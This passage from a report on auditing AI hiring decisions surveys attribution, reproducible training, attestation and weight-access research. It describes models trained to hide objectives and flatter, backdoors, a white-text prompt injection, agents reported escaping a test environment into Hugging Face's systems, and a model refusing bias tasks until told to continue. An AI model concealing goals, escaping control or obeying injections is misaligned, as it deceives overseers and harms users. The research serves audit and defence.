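Which training examples appear to matter also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's measure of similarity, or shared words. Those using the same kind of information agreed moderately on which examples mattered, but agreement across kinds was low and varied with the task. Karim's expert and the company's could therefore blame different documents, much as two analysts can draw different circuits for the same behaviour.

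Applying influence functions to a large model takes a lot of storage. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) traced the outputs of Apertus, a fully open model with 70 billion weights, to 3.8 million examples from its later training. The compressed gradients took up about 1.4 terabytes, and a batch of 1,000 queries took 14 minutes. To check accuracy, they retrained a small GPT-2 model without each of 50 examples in turn. The estimated effects correlated at 0.40 with the real ones, which is better than guessing but much too weak to settle a dispute about one document. They have not tested the method on the text from a model's first stage of training, which is usually far larger.

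Estimating the influence of training data might work better on a company's own data. If the freight company had trained its copy of the model further on a few thousand of its recruiters' past decisions, an auditor with those decisions could estimate the influence of each. The auditor could also test the effect directly by repeating the further training without one recruiter's decisions and checking whether the model still marked down foreign degrees.

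### Searching for matching text

Searching for the model's words in its training data takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built for Ai2's fully open OLMo models, looks for exact matches among 4.6 trillion tokens from 3.2 billion documents. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response because the researchers sorted every position in the data by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It then displays the longest and most unusual matches with their source documents.

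The search does not use the model's weights, so it would return the same documents if a person had typed the response. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as a cause. If an OLMo model had written Karim's assessment, OLMoTrace might find "not enough recent experience" on recruitment websites, which could explain the model's wording but not its verdict.

Searching the training data for text that matches a model's output may reveal little about its decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by a 32-billion-weight OLMo model. About 86 per cent of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and only about 1 per cent in the decision itself. This is partly because decisions are short, but a single word like "reject" has no traceable source anyway. Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. In tests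 on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a longer passage stopped OLMoTrace from ranking the true source first.

All these methods need the training data. NLA descriptions gave a clue to why Claude had answered an English prompt in Russian, and Anthropic's researchers could trace the problem to faulty training data because they had that data.

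### A training run that outsiders can check

A developer who publishes training data might still leave something out, and a few hidden examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, a secret behaviour that a particular input triggers. An outsider with enough computers could repeat the published training process and compare the resulting weights with the released ones. The two sets of weights would differ even if the developer had been honest, because computers round their results slightly differently from one run to the next.

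In half precision, a common 16-bit number format, the only whole numbers available between 2,048 and 4,096 are even. The sum 2,048 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds back to 2,048, so the order of addition matters:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048

2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

Training involves a huge number of such sums, and different chips add the numbers in different orders. The small differences accumulate, so the outsider can't tell whether a mismatch in the weights comes from rounding or from undisclosed data.

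In September 2026, Gensyn released Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion weights, to solve this problem. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes software that adds numbers in the same order on every supported chip, generates the same random numbers everywhere, and feeds in the data in the same order regardless of how many machines are used. Gensyn published the data, the code, a copy of the weights from every 100 steps of training, and a hash for each step. A hash is a short value computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different hash.

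Anyone can now repeat a single step of Open-1B's training on an ordinary computer and check that the hash matches. The original run took roughly 85,000 steps and about four weeks on 48 high-end chips. No one person could repeat all of it on an ordinary computer, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Training with this method ran about five times slower than with standard software. Gensyn used only a tenth as much data as Ai2 did for a comparable OLMo model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests.

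This comes close to Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal to let a third party repeat the training of a hiring algorithm. Repeating the training could expose a developer who had secretly added examples. An auditor can be certain which documents went into the training but still has to work out what the model learned from them, so Donaghy and colleagues go too far in saying that an auditor can be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". If a company trains Open-1B further to screen applicants, Gensyn's hashes don't cover that stage.

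### What a record of the decision must contain

A complete history of the model would still not show how the freight company used it. To reconstruct the decision, an auditor needs records that only the company can keep:

| What the company should keep | Why it matters in Karim's case |
|---|---|
| The exact weights, including any further training | The company's copy may differ from the public one |
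| The whole instruction, including any hidden system prompt | Telling the model to accept only the top 10 per cent could change the verdict |
| The application as the model received it | Software may have shortened or rearranged it |
| Retrieved documents and the results of any software tools | The manager's email about "the local market" may have been among them |
| The temperature, random seed and other sampling settings | They show how much of the outcome was luck |
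| The versions of the software and the type of chip | They affect rounding |
| The full output, including any reasoning | A new run may produce a different assessment |
| The rule that turned the output into an action | A score may count as a pass at one company and a failure at another |
| Later changes by people, with names and times | A recruiter may have overruled the model |

A system prompt is an instruction that the operator places before the user's material and usually keeps hidden. When a model produces a score, software outside the model applies the rule for acting on it, so the rule is easy to overlook. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) recommends recording the threshold in force for each decision, since a company can change it without altering the weights.

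The records needed to investigate an AI system's decision are often scattered among configuration files, software logs and emails. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When a customer complains months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and settings it had, whether anyone had made an emergency fix, and who had approved it. Ojewale and colleagues propose a single chronological log that also covers approvals and makes later tampering detectable.

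Their second example is a hospital where a model drafts notes that doctors are supposed to check. The investigators want to know how often the doctors accept a draft almost unchanged. The same information would matter at the freight company. If a recruiter approved every "reject" within a few seconds, the company could hardly claim that a person had considered Karim's application. If the recruiter often overruled the model, the auditor would also have to investigate the recruiter's decisions, with all the difficulties of auditing a human.

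A record can also have every required field and still be useless. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes that a reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. If nobody can work through it again, the record should state why. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of invented records and ran them through a program that checks their format. The program rejected every version that lacked a required field but accepted all the other faulty versions. It also accepted a record whose most important fields were empty. Brandes also examined 25 real statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for removing or restricting content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the content broke the rule.

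The record also has to be true, and an auditor can't establish that by checking the record alone. Brandes cites a survey in which some practitioners described colleagues who falsified records or adjusted their timing. The freight company could keep an immaculate log of a model it never used. The obvious way to test the log is to rerun the decision and compare the results.

### Why a replay can differ

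Even if the company kept everything in the table and had set the temperature to zero, an auditor could run the model on the same input and get a different assessment. That difference alone wouldn't show that the company falsified anything.

Rounding is again the reason. A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that this matters more than the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish, which many people blame. Repeating the same multiplication on the same numbers a thousand times gave identical results, but sending a language model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero produced 80 different answers.

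The changes can affect substance as well as wording. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave a model 1,319 school mathematics problems and found that changing only how busy the server was altered its answers to 33 of them. They write the output y as a function of everything that can affect it:

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model's weights and code, and D the deployment, which includes the software version and the type of chip. T is a set of technical choices fixed in advance. B is the state of the batch, which depends on what other people asked at the same moment. A company could record everything else and still not have B. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that saving the random seed doesn't help, because the seed fixes the random draws but not the small errors in the probabilities.

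Most of these errors are harmless because they change a word only if two candidates are almost tied or a random draw falls right on the boundary between them. But an assessment contains dozens of words, and once one changes, everything after it can change too. A replay is therefore least reliable for close decisions like Karim's.

Engineers can prevent the problem by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab got the same answer all 1,000 times, but a test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. Later work has reduced the slowdown. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a popular program for running language models, cut it from about 62 per cent to 34 per cent. *LLM-42* (2026) guarantees repeatable output only for the requests that need it, by generating text at full speed, checking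 it and redoing any part that fails. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a standard size, so that a request gets the same result whatever else is in the batch.

Xin and colleagues found that many of the fast calculation routines are already consistent, and that inconsistencies arise when the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routines beforehand. On models with 30 and 70 billion weights, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, while the repeatable modes built into two popular programs took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. The slowdown is therefore no longer a good excuse for running a hiring model in a way that nobody can repeat. But the company has to turn the feature on before it makes the decision, and keep the same software and chips available for the auditor.

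An auditor can check a saved assessment by running it back through the model, rather than generating a new one, and computing how probable each word was at the point where the model supposedly generated it. Rounding changes these probabilities only slightly, so if a word in the log had almost no chance of being generated, something in the log is probably wrong.

### Proving which model ran

The simplest check on the weights is to compare the hash of the company's file with the hash of the public release. If the hashes match, the company has the public model. Otherwise, the auditor knows only that the files differ, not whether someone retrained the model on biased decisions or merely converted it to a smaller format. Neither result shows which file the company used on the day it rejected Karim. To show that, the company would at least have had to log the hash at the time and give it to someone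 who couldn't alter it later.

Statistics can link the weights to the text. Suppose the company claims to have used model A, and the auditor suspects it used a cheaper model, B. The auditor computes the probability of the saved assessment under each, with the same instruction and settings. If the assessment is 80 tokens long and A gives each token a probability 5 per cent higher than B does on average, the whole text is about 50 times as probable under A:

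1.05⁸⁰ ≈ 50

This would be fairly good evidence for the company. Twenty such assessments would be overwhelming evidence, provided the company hadn't invented them by running A afterwards.

An auditor who has no particular substitute in mind can also test the company's live system. The auditor sends a few hundred prompts to both the live system and a downloaded copy of the declared model, then checks whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance. Outsiders have no copy of a closed model to compare against, so they can only watch for changes over time, as Chauvin and colleagues did.

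Either test could miss a small, targeted change. If someone had changed the company's copy only to make it reject applicants with foreign degrees, its answers to general questions might look normal. To catch this, the auditor would need to include job applications with foreign degrees in the test prompts. A test of the live system also shows only what the company runs today.

### A checkable decision with secret weights

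Secure hardware can produce evidence at the moment of the decision. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs that hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. An outsider can check the signature from anywhere. This procedure is called remote attestation.

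*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) proposes applying it to public research funding. In the proposal, an agency uses a language model to help score applications, and a panel of people makes the final decisions. The agency wants to keep the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. But applicants need to know that the agency used the model and guide it had approved.

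In Bicakci's design, the agency first publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring guide, instruction and software. When a proposal arrives, the system hashes the original file. It then removes hidden material, such as an instruction in white text to give full marks, and records anything suspicious. The model scores the cleaned text inside the protected area. Before the result leaves, the processor signs a package containing the scores, the time, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the complete input and everything loaded into the protected area.

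An applicant who appeals can ask an independent body to check the package. Without seeing any weights, that body can confirm that the agency scored the file the applicant submitted, using the approved model and guide, and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. Karim, by contrast, can download every weight of the model that supposedly rejected her, but she can't prove that it did without similar evidence from the freight company.

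Bicakci adds that attestation can't show whether a score was fair or correct, so a biased model with a bad scoring guide would pass every check. The design also relies on the chip manufacturer to protect its keys, and on someone to keep the list of approved hashes honestly. Bicakci would prefer that a body other than the agency keep the list. The design remains a proposal, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the scoring. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model or the input. For models with tens of billions of weights, such proofs still require far too much computation.

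The design has another weakness, which matters whenever a model samples its text at random. A signed package proves that a particular run took place, but not that it was the only one. In the invented tests, the model advanced Karim in 46 per cent of fresh runs. A company that wanted to reject her could keep running the model until it did, and three attempts would be enough about 90 per cent of the time:

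1 − 0.46³ ≈ 0.90

The company could then file the package from the run that ended in rejection and discard the others, and every signature would be valid. To prevent this, the protected area could number its runs so that an auditor would notice a missing one. Alternatively, the agency or company could commit to a random seed before seeing the application.

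## How much access to weights improves an audit

An auditor with the weights can do everything an auditor with query access can, so the extra access shouldn't make an audit worse if the auditor ignores whatever doesn't help. To measure how much it improves an audit, researchers give investigators the same task with different kinds of access and compare the results.

### The case for looking inside

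In early 2024, outside auditors of the leading closed models could usually do little more than send them queries. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a rigorous audit needs more than this. A model accepts far too many inputs for anyone to try them all, so queries can reveal a fault but can't show that there is none. An auditor who never thinks to test foreign degrees may miss a bias against them, even after submitting thousands of other test applications. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

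Access to a model's weights lets auditors run more kinds of tests. They can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. They can train a copy of the model further to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back. They can also test what information the activations contain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against tailoring than any collection of untailored answers.

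By the same reasoning, if no probe could detect from the activations whether the model had represented Karim as a mother, motherhood could hardly have counted against her in the model's decision. In practice, activations contain so much information that a probe will often find something, whether or not the model used it. Inspection can't give complete assurance either. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant behaviour that nobody could feasibly detect, even from the weights.

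Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. An open-weight release usually leaves most of this out. A developer can also give auditors the benefits of weight access without publishing anything, for example by letting them run their analyses on its servers or at its offices. Those benefits therefore don't by themselves justify releasing the weights openly.

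Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least query access, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system under investigation, whatever kind of model it uses. This is compatible with the position above, since the weights alone don't show what the freight company's system does with an application.

A 2025 experiment seemed to support giving auditors more access. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded it and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams that didn't know the objective then tried to discover it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed.

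This was a realistic test, with skilled people working on a model trained to deceive them. But only one team worked without the weights, and another team with the same access might have succeeded. The successful teams also had the training data, which most open-weight releases don't include, so the result doesn't show what they would have achieved with the weights alone.

### Finding planted behaviour

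People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent that could start afresh each time. Its 56 test models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some slightly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour either with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess.

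The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat as its only tool, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs.

The three most effective additions needed no access to activations. One had the model continue raw text instead of answering a user, which raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent. Another had the model write the user's next message (53.2 per cent), and the third supplied the opening words of the model's answer (51.6 per cent). In each case, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts for the investigator to use. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the investigator never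 tried it.

Tools that read or altered activations had mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, the tools lowered success by three to four percentage points. The worst tool, with a success rate of 22.3 per cent, added a pattern to the activations that was supposed to make the model more honest. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

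One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which led it to features about regulation. Activation oracles raised this to 14, but two of the query techniques each reached 15. None of the internal tools helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. Having the model write users' messages exposed the behaviour in nearly every run on two versions of the model, because the invented users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

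Some of the failures were due to the investigator, Haiku. A model that cheated on programming problems had active features for the format of programming contests, but Haiku kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used this clue better. But Karvonen and colleagues found that much stronger models gained nothing from three such tools when predicting the effects of edits to a prompt, so the investigator's ability can't be the whole explanation.

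Open weights are still useful even though the query techniques succeed. Having the model continue raw text or write the user's side of a conversation requires full control over its input. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has that control, but a company that offers only a chat window may not allow either technique. Much of the practical benefit of weight access may come from being able to ask the model anything, in any format, which doesn't require examining its activations.

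### When the model won't explain itself

Queries work well when a model's output reveals its bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answered clinical questions and asked an AI auditor to identify them. When the auditor could only use queries, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often a model's chain of thought explicitly used the bias. In a case like Karim's, a screener that penalises foreign degrees without mentioning them is the kind that queries are most likely to miss, unless the auditor already suspects this bias and tests for it.

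*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed et al., 2026) controlled for this by varying how models were trained to explain their decisions. The researchers trained each of 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a secret rule that used one to four of the ten pieces of information it was given. A third of the models also learned to state the real rule, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on entirely different information, and the rest had no training in explanation.

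An AI auditor saw ten decisions by a model and wrote the rule it thought the model was following. Another AI applied that rule to new cases, and the researchers counted how often its predictions matched the model's decisions. Some auditors also received the model's explanations or the output of one internal tool for the same ten decisions.

When the explanations were honest, an auditor who read them did at least as well as one using any internal tool. When explanations were missing or false, gradient-based tools helped most. They measured how strongly each piece of information pushed the model towards yes or no, and raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit. An automated search that ran 78 further experiments over about 25 hours found only slight improvements on the gradient-based tools.

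Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here D is the set of decisions the auditor has seen, V is the model's explanation, X is a new case, Y is the model's decision on it, and W is the tool's output. I measures how much someone who already knew D, V and X would learn about Y from W. If an honest explanation or enough test cases already determine Y, I is zero and the tool doesn't help the auditor predict Y. An impressive result from a tool that examines the model's internals is therefore weak evidence that access to weights improves an audit until someone has checked what an auditor could learn without the tool.

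The gradients apparently worked because they reflected which information drove the decision. The other tools mostly showed what information the case contained, whether or not the model used it. An auditor of the freight company's model can expect to find plenty of signs that it detected a foreign degree, but needs evidence that the degree affected the decision.

The rules in this experiment were much simpler than anything a general language model uses to assess an applicant, and the models had only about two billion weights. Zhong and colleagues consider this a favourable setting for the tools because each rule was short and used a known number of facts. But Karim's auditor has one advantage over theirs. Instead of studying ten cases chosen at random, the auditor can choose thousands for the model to decide.

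### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor who can't get access may be able to get more data or computing power. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied all three together. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network to stand in for the auditor. They measured data by the number of queries or conversations the network could use, and computing power by the number of weights it had. At the lowest level of access, the network saw only the audited model's answer. Higher levels added the scores behind the answer, then the activations of one layer at a time, starting nearest the output.

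The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Full access to the activations reduced the auditor's average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while a larger auditor network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditor's network had at least 10,000 weights.

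This is expected, because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so anyone who sees enough outputs can calculate it. To compare how often the freight company's model advances applicants with foreign and local degrees, an auditor should ask for more runs before asking for activations.

Access mattered much more in the second task, detecting a dishonest company. When the auditor sent a query, the company sometimes returned the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the decision while looking plausible. For example, the auditor might submit an application with a foreign degree, and the company might secretly replace it with one from a local graduate and report "advance", a decision that looks normal by itself.

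Goyal and colleagues scored how well the auditor separated manipulated responses from honest ones, using the same scale as Karvonen and colleagues, where guessing scores 0.5. An auditor that saw only the decision scored about 0.5, regardless of how much data or computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08 to the auditor's score on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, probably because it is nearest the input and retains more information about which input the model actually received.

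Those gains add up to a score of about 0.69, averaged over every amount of data and computing power. With an open-weight model, the auditor can compare the company's answers with those of a downloaded copy, which is a much better test, provided the company runs that model. With a closed model, the auditor can't make this comparison and depends on activations that the company supplies. A dishonest company could falsify those too, although falsifying several layers consistently is harder than changing a "reject" to an "advance".

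The third task was to tell whether a language model was lying. Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight models with between 24 and 72 billion weights. In the training examples, instructions told the models to answer true-or-false questions either truthfully or deceptively. The auditor saw the questions and answers but not those instructions. It received between 100 and 3,000 transcripts with correct labels to learn from, and the researchers scored it in the same way as before. The average scores show how data and access can substitute for each other:

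| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Goyal and colleagues draw level curves through results like these, each connecting the combinations of resources that give the same score. The curve for a score of about 0.9 passes near two corners of the table. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations does almost as well as one with 100 transcripts and activations from a single layer, so thirty times as much data nearly makes up for the missing access. Without activations, no amount of data in the experiment reached 0.98 on average.

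Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the auditor's score, so a company could share activations from one layer instead of all of them with little loss to the audit. How much each level of access helps varies between models, though. Using only the text of the answers, the auditor scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, the only model for which deeper layers kept helping. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore work poorly for another.

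The scores also fell sharply when the kind of lie changed. With full access and the most data, the auditor averaged 0.99 on instructed lies but only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a harmful question. More training data often made the scores on these other kinds slightly worse, and access to activations also lowered the score for one of them. The auditor had probably learned to detect signs that a model had been told to lie, which don't help when it hasn't been. Nobody told the model that assessed Karim to conceal anything, so a lie detector trained this way might miss an omission in that model's assessment even with every activation available.

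These experiments also assume that the auditor may investigate freely. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation after OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Better access to activations would not have made up for the questions they weren't allowed to pursue.

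### Reading the weights directly

All these methods involve running the model. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues showed that an AI model can sometimes learn what a network does just by reading its weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network trained to play a video game, with no tools and no way to run it. Astra identified the game as *Breakout* with 99 per cent confidence, and it was right about all four of the game-playing networks it read. When others repeated the test with the weights shuffled, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had been using the arrangement of the weights.

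This is promising for auditors, who might be able to learn what a model does from its weights without running a single query. But the task was easier than it sounds. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points out that the networks' inputs corresponded directly to squares on the game board and carried labels such as "agent". Three lines of code can map the squares that the first layer responds to most strongly. In *Breakout*, the player's paddle appears on this map as a line along the bottom, whereas a hiring model's weights contain no such picture of a job applicant.

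Takehi and colleagues also had Astra repair Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that tended to get stuck repeating itself. Astra traced the problem to two layers and changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* (Honnibal, 2026) explains that Astra relied on programs it wrote to analyse the weights and on running the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Astra read weights without any tools only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights.

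The experiment closest to an audit asked Astra to compare two versions of a language model with 270 million weights and pick the one trained to flatter users. *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) reports that Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights, even though it could write programs to study them. Once it could choose texts, run them through the models and see which earlier words each model attended to, it was right about all three pairs, which guessing would achieve one time in eight. Even Astra seems to have needed to run the models to tell which one was trained to flatter.

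Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether the weights were needed at all. They trained small networks to predict whether patients would die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so the researchers knew every relationship in the data and could plant new ones. In some networks, the risk of death began to rise when an invented laboratory value l went above 6:

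addition to the log-odds of death = 0.9 × max(l − 6, 0)

In some cases, the risk rose only when two laboratory values were both high. GPT-6 Astra had to explain what each network computed and write a simple formula that reproduced the network's predictions. Liu and Yang counted a planted relationship as recovered if it appeared in the formula with the right sign and at least half its true strength.

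Without tools, Astra recovered the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered the single-value relationship in all three runs but the two-value relationship in only one of three. The larger networks required more arithmetic than Astra could do without tools, so it described how the network behaved near an average patient and assumed the same pattern held everywhere.

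Liu and Yang then gave Astra a calculator that could run short programs. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. In 12 of the 39 runs, the calculator could supply the network's predictions but not its weights, and Astra did as well in those runs as in the others.

They also built a network with the sort of bias that worries auditors. They lowered the recorded risk for women farmers over 65, as would happen if families took dying patients home and the hospital never recorded the deaths. The network learned to underestimate the risk to this group, which made up about 4 per cent of patients. With the calculator, Astra identified the group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with predictions alone. On a matching network without the bias, it raised one false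 alarm, in a run with the weights. A short search program also found the group, in less than a second, but it put the age limit at 70, and its designers knew what kind of group to look for.

The wording of the task made more difference than access to the weights did. In runs without the calculator, Astra at first declined 17 of 21 requests to find or repair a bias, on the correct grounds that the requests didn't define an unbiased prediction. The refusals stopped when the researchers added a paragraph telling it to choose a sensible definition and continue.

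Liu and Yang have good evidence that access to weights adds nothing when an auditor can freely query a simple network. Their largest network had 20 inputs, and its predictions changed smoothly as those inputs changed, so a program could explore it thoroughly. But the freight company's language model has seven billion weights, making it about 180,000 times as large, and a job application can vary in more ways than anyone can list. An auditor can still use queries to answer a precise question about Karim's degree, though no practical number of queries would reveal everything that might count against an applicant.

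The result also depends on unlimited queries. Liu and Yang describe a separate study of small networks for planning radiotherapy, in which Claude Opus 5.5 was better at finding planted flaws from the weights than from a limited number of queries without a calculator. The weights are therefore more useful to an auditor when a company limits queries.

### Internal evidence from the wrong case

Access to weights can also make an audit report less reliable. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small open-weight model, Qwen 2.5 7B, write 600 reports on 60 passages of AI law and policy. Each report had to explain what the passage required and cite evidence for its claims. Yoo varied the evidence supplied to the model but kept the passages and instructions the same.

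Some reports drew on notes about the passage, such as selected quotations. Others drew on internal evidence from a second model, Gemma 2 2B, that had processed the passage. This evidence included the labels of active SAE features and the words that looked most likely from the model's intermediate layers. Five reviewers helped to write reference answers and score the reports from 1 to 5. Higher scores were better in every category except misuse, which covered citing irrelevant internal evidence or reading too much into it.

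| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Internal evidence hardly changed how often the reports were right, but reports based on it alone were worse at showing why. Reports that combined it with notes on the passage were the most useful, though they also had much more evidence to draw on, an average of about 23 items compared with three for the notes alone. In all 60 cases, even these reports misused internal evidence more than the reports based on notes alone.

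In another version, Yoo gave the auditing model internal evidence from a different case without telling it. The reports cited this irrelevant evidence 9.65 times on average, almost as often as other reports cited the right evidence (10.13 times). Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. In those reports, the model had reached its conclusions by reading the passage and then supported them with evidence from the other case. Only three of the 39 reports included a warning that any of the evidence was weak.

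The auditing model was small, and a stronger one might have noticed the mismatch. The task also gave it little need for internal evidence, since everything it had to explain was in the passage. But a human expert could mislead a judge in the same way. Suppose an expert shows, by changing Karim's application, that her foreign degree made a rejection more likely. The expert then adds a page of SAE features with labels such as "overseas university", taken by mistake from another applicant's file. The conclusion would still be right, and the judge would have no reason to doubt the extra page. If the company's lawyers discovered the mistake, they could use it to discredit the sound part of the report too.

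The expert could guard against this by repeating Yoo's test. A colleague would prepare a second set of internal evidence from another applicant's file, remove anything that identified the source, and ask the expert to interpret both sets without knowing which was Karim's. If the two interpretations were much the same, the expert should leave out the internal evidence and rely on the changed applications.

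## What each party needs to see

Nadia Karim, the freight company, a judge, a regulator and a journalist might all ask why the model rejected her. Each would need different evidence. Anyone can download the model, but most of them would have trouble getting the other evidence they need.

### Two meanings of "grey-box"

Policy proposals usually divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but researchers define "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial access to a model's internals, such as token probabilities or some of the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to what a company running someone else's model normally holds, such as logs, prompts and retrieved documents,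 but not the weights. If a law promised Karim's expert grey-box access without defining it, the freight company might hand over token probabilities and withhold its logs.

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model doesn't fit either scheme well. That person has white-box access by Charnock and colleagues' definition. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term only for investigators who also have the training data and training records, though they accept that access is often incomplete in practice.

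Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate their categories with an invented incident. A financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs with the documents the assistant retrieved, but it can't inspect the model. The developer can test whether someone tampered with the training data. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to probe the system from outside or build a substitute model, and can draw only weak conclusions.

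If the model had open weights, the regulator could run the real one instead of a substitute. But if the cause was a corrupted document in the firm's own files, the weights would contain no trace of it.

The same researchers rank evidence by how quickly it disappears. Activations and the assembled text the model processed disappear first, followed by logs and stores of retrieved documents. Weights and training records last longest. Publishing the weights therefore preserves some of the evidence least likely to disappear, but the freight company could still delete its logs the next morning.

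### Five parties, different evidence

The table uses the four meanings of "Why did it reject her?": what change would have altered the outcome, how the model processed the application, where its tendencies came from, and whether the reasons were good.

| Party | Main questions | Material | Skill and money | What open weights supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
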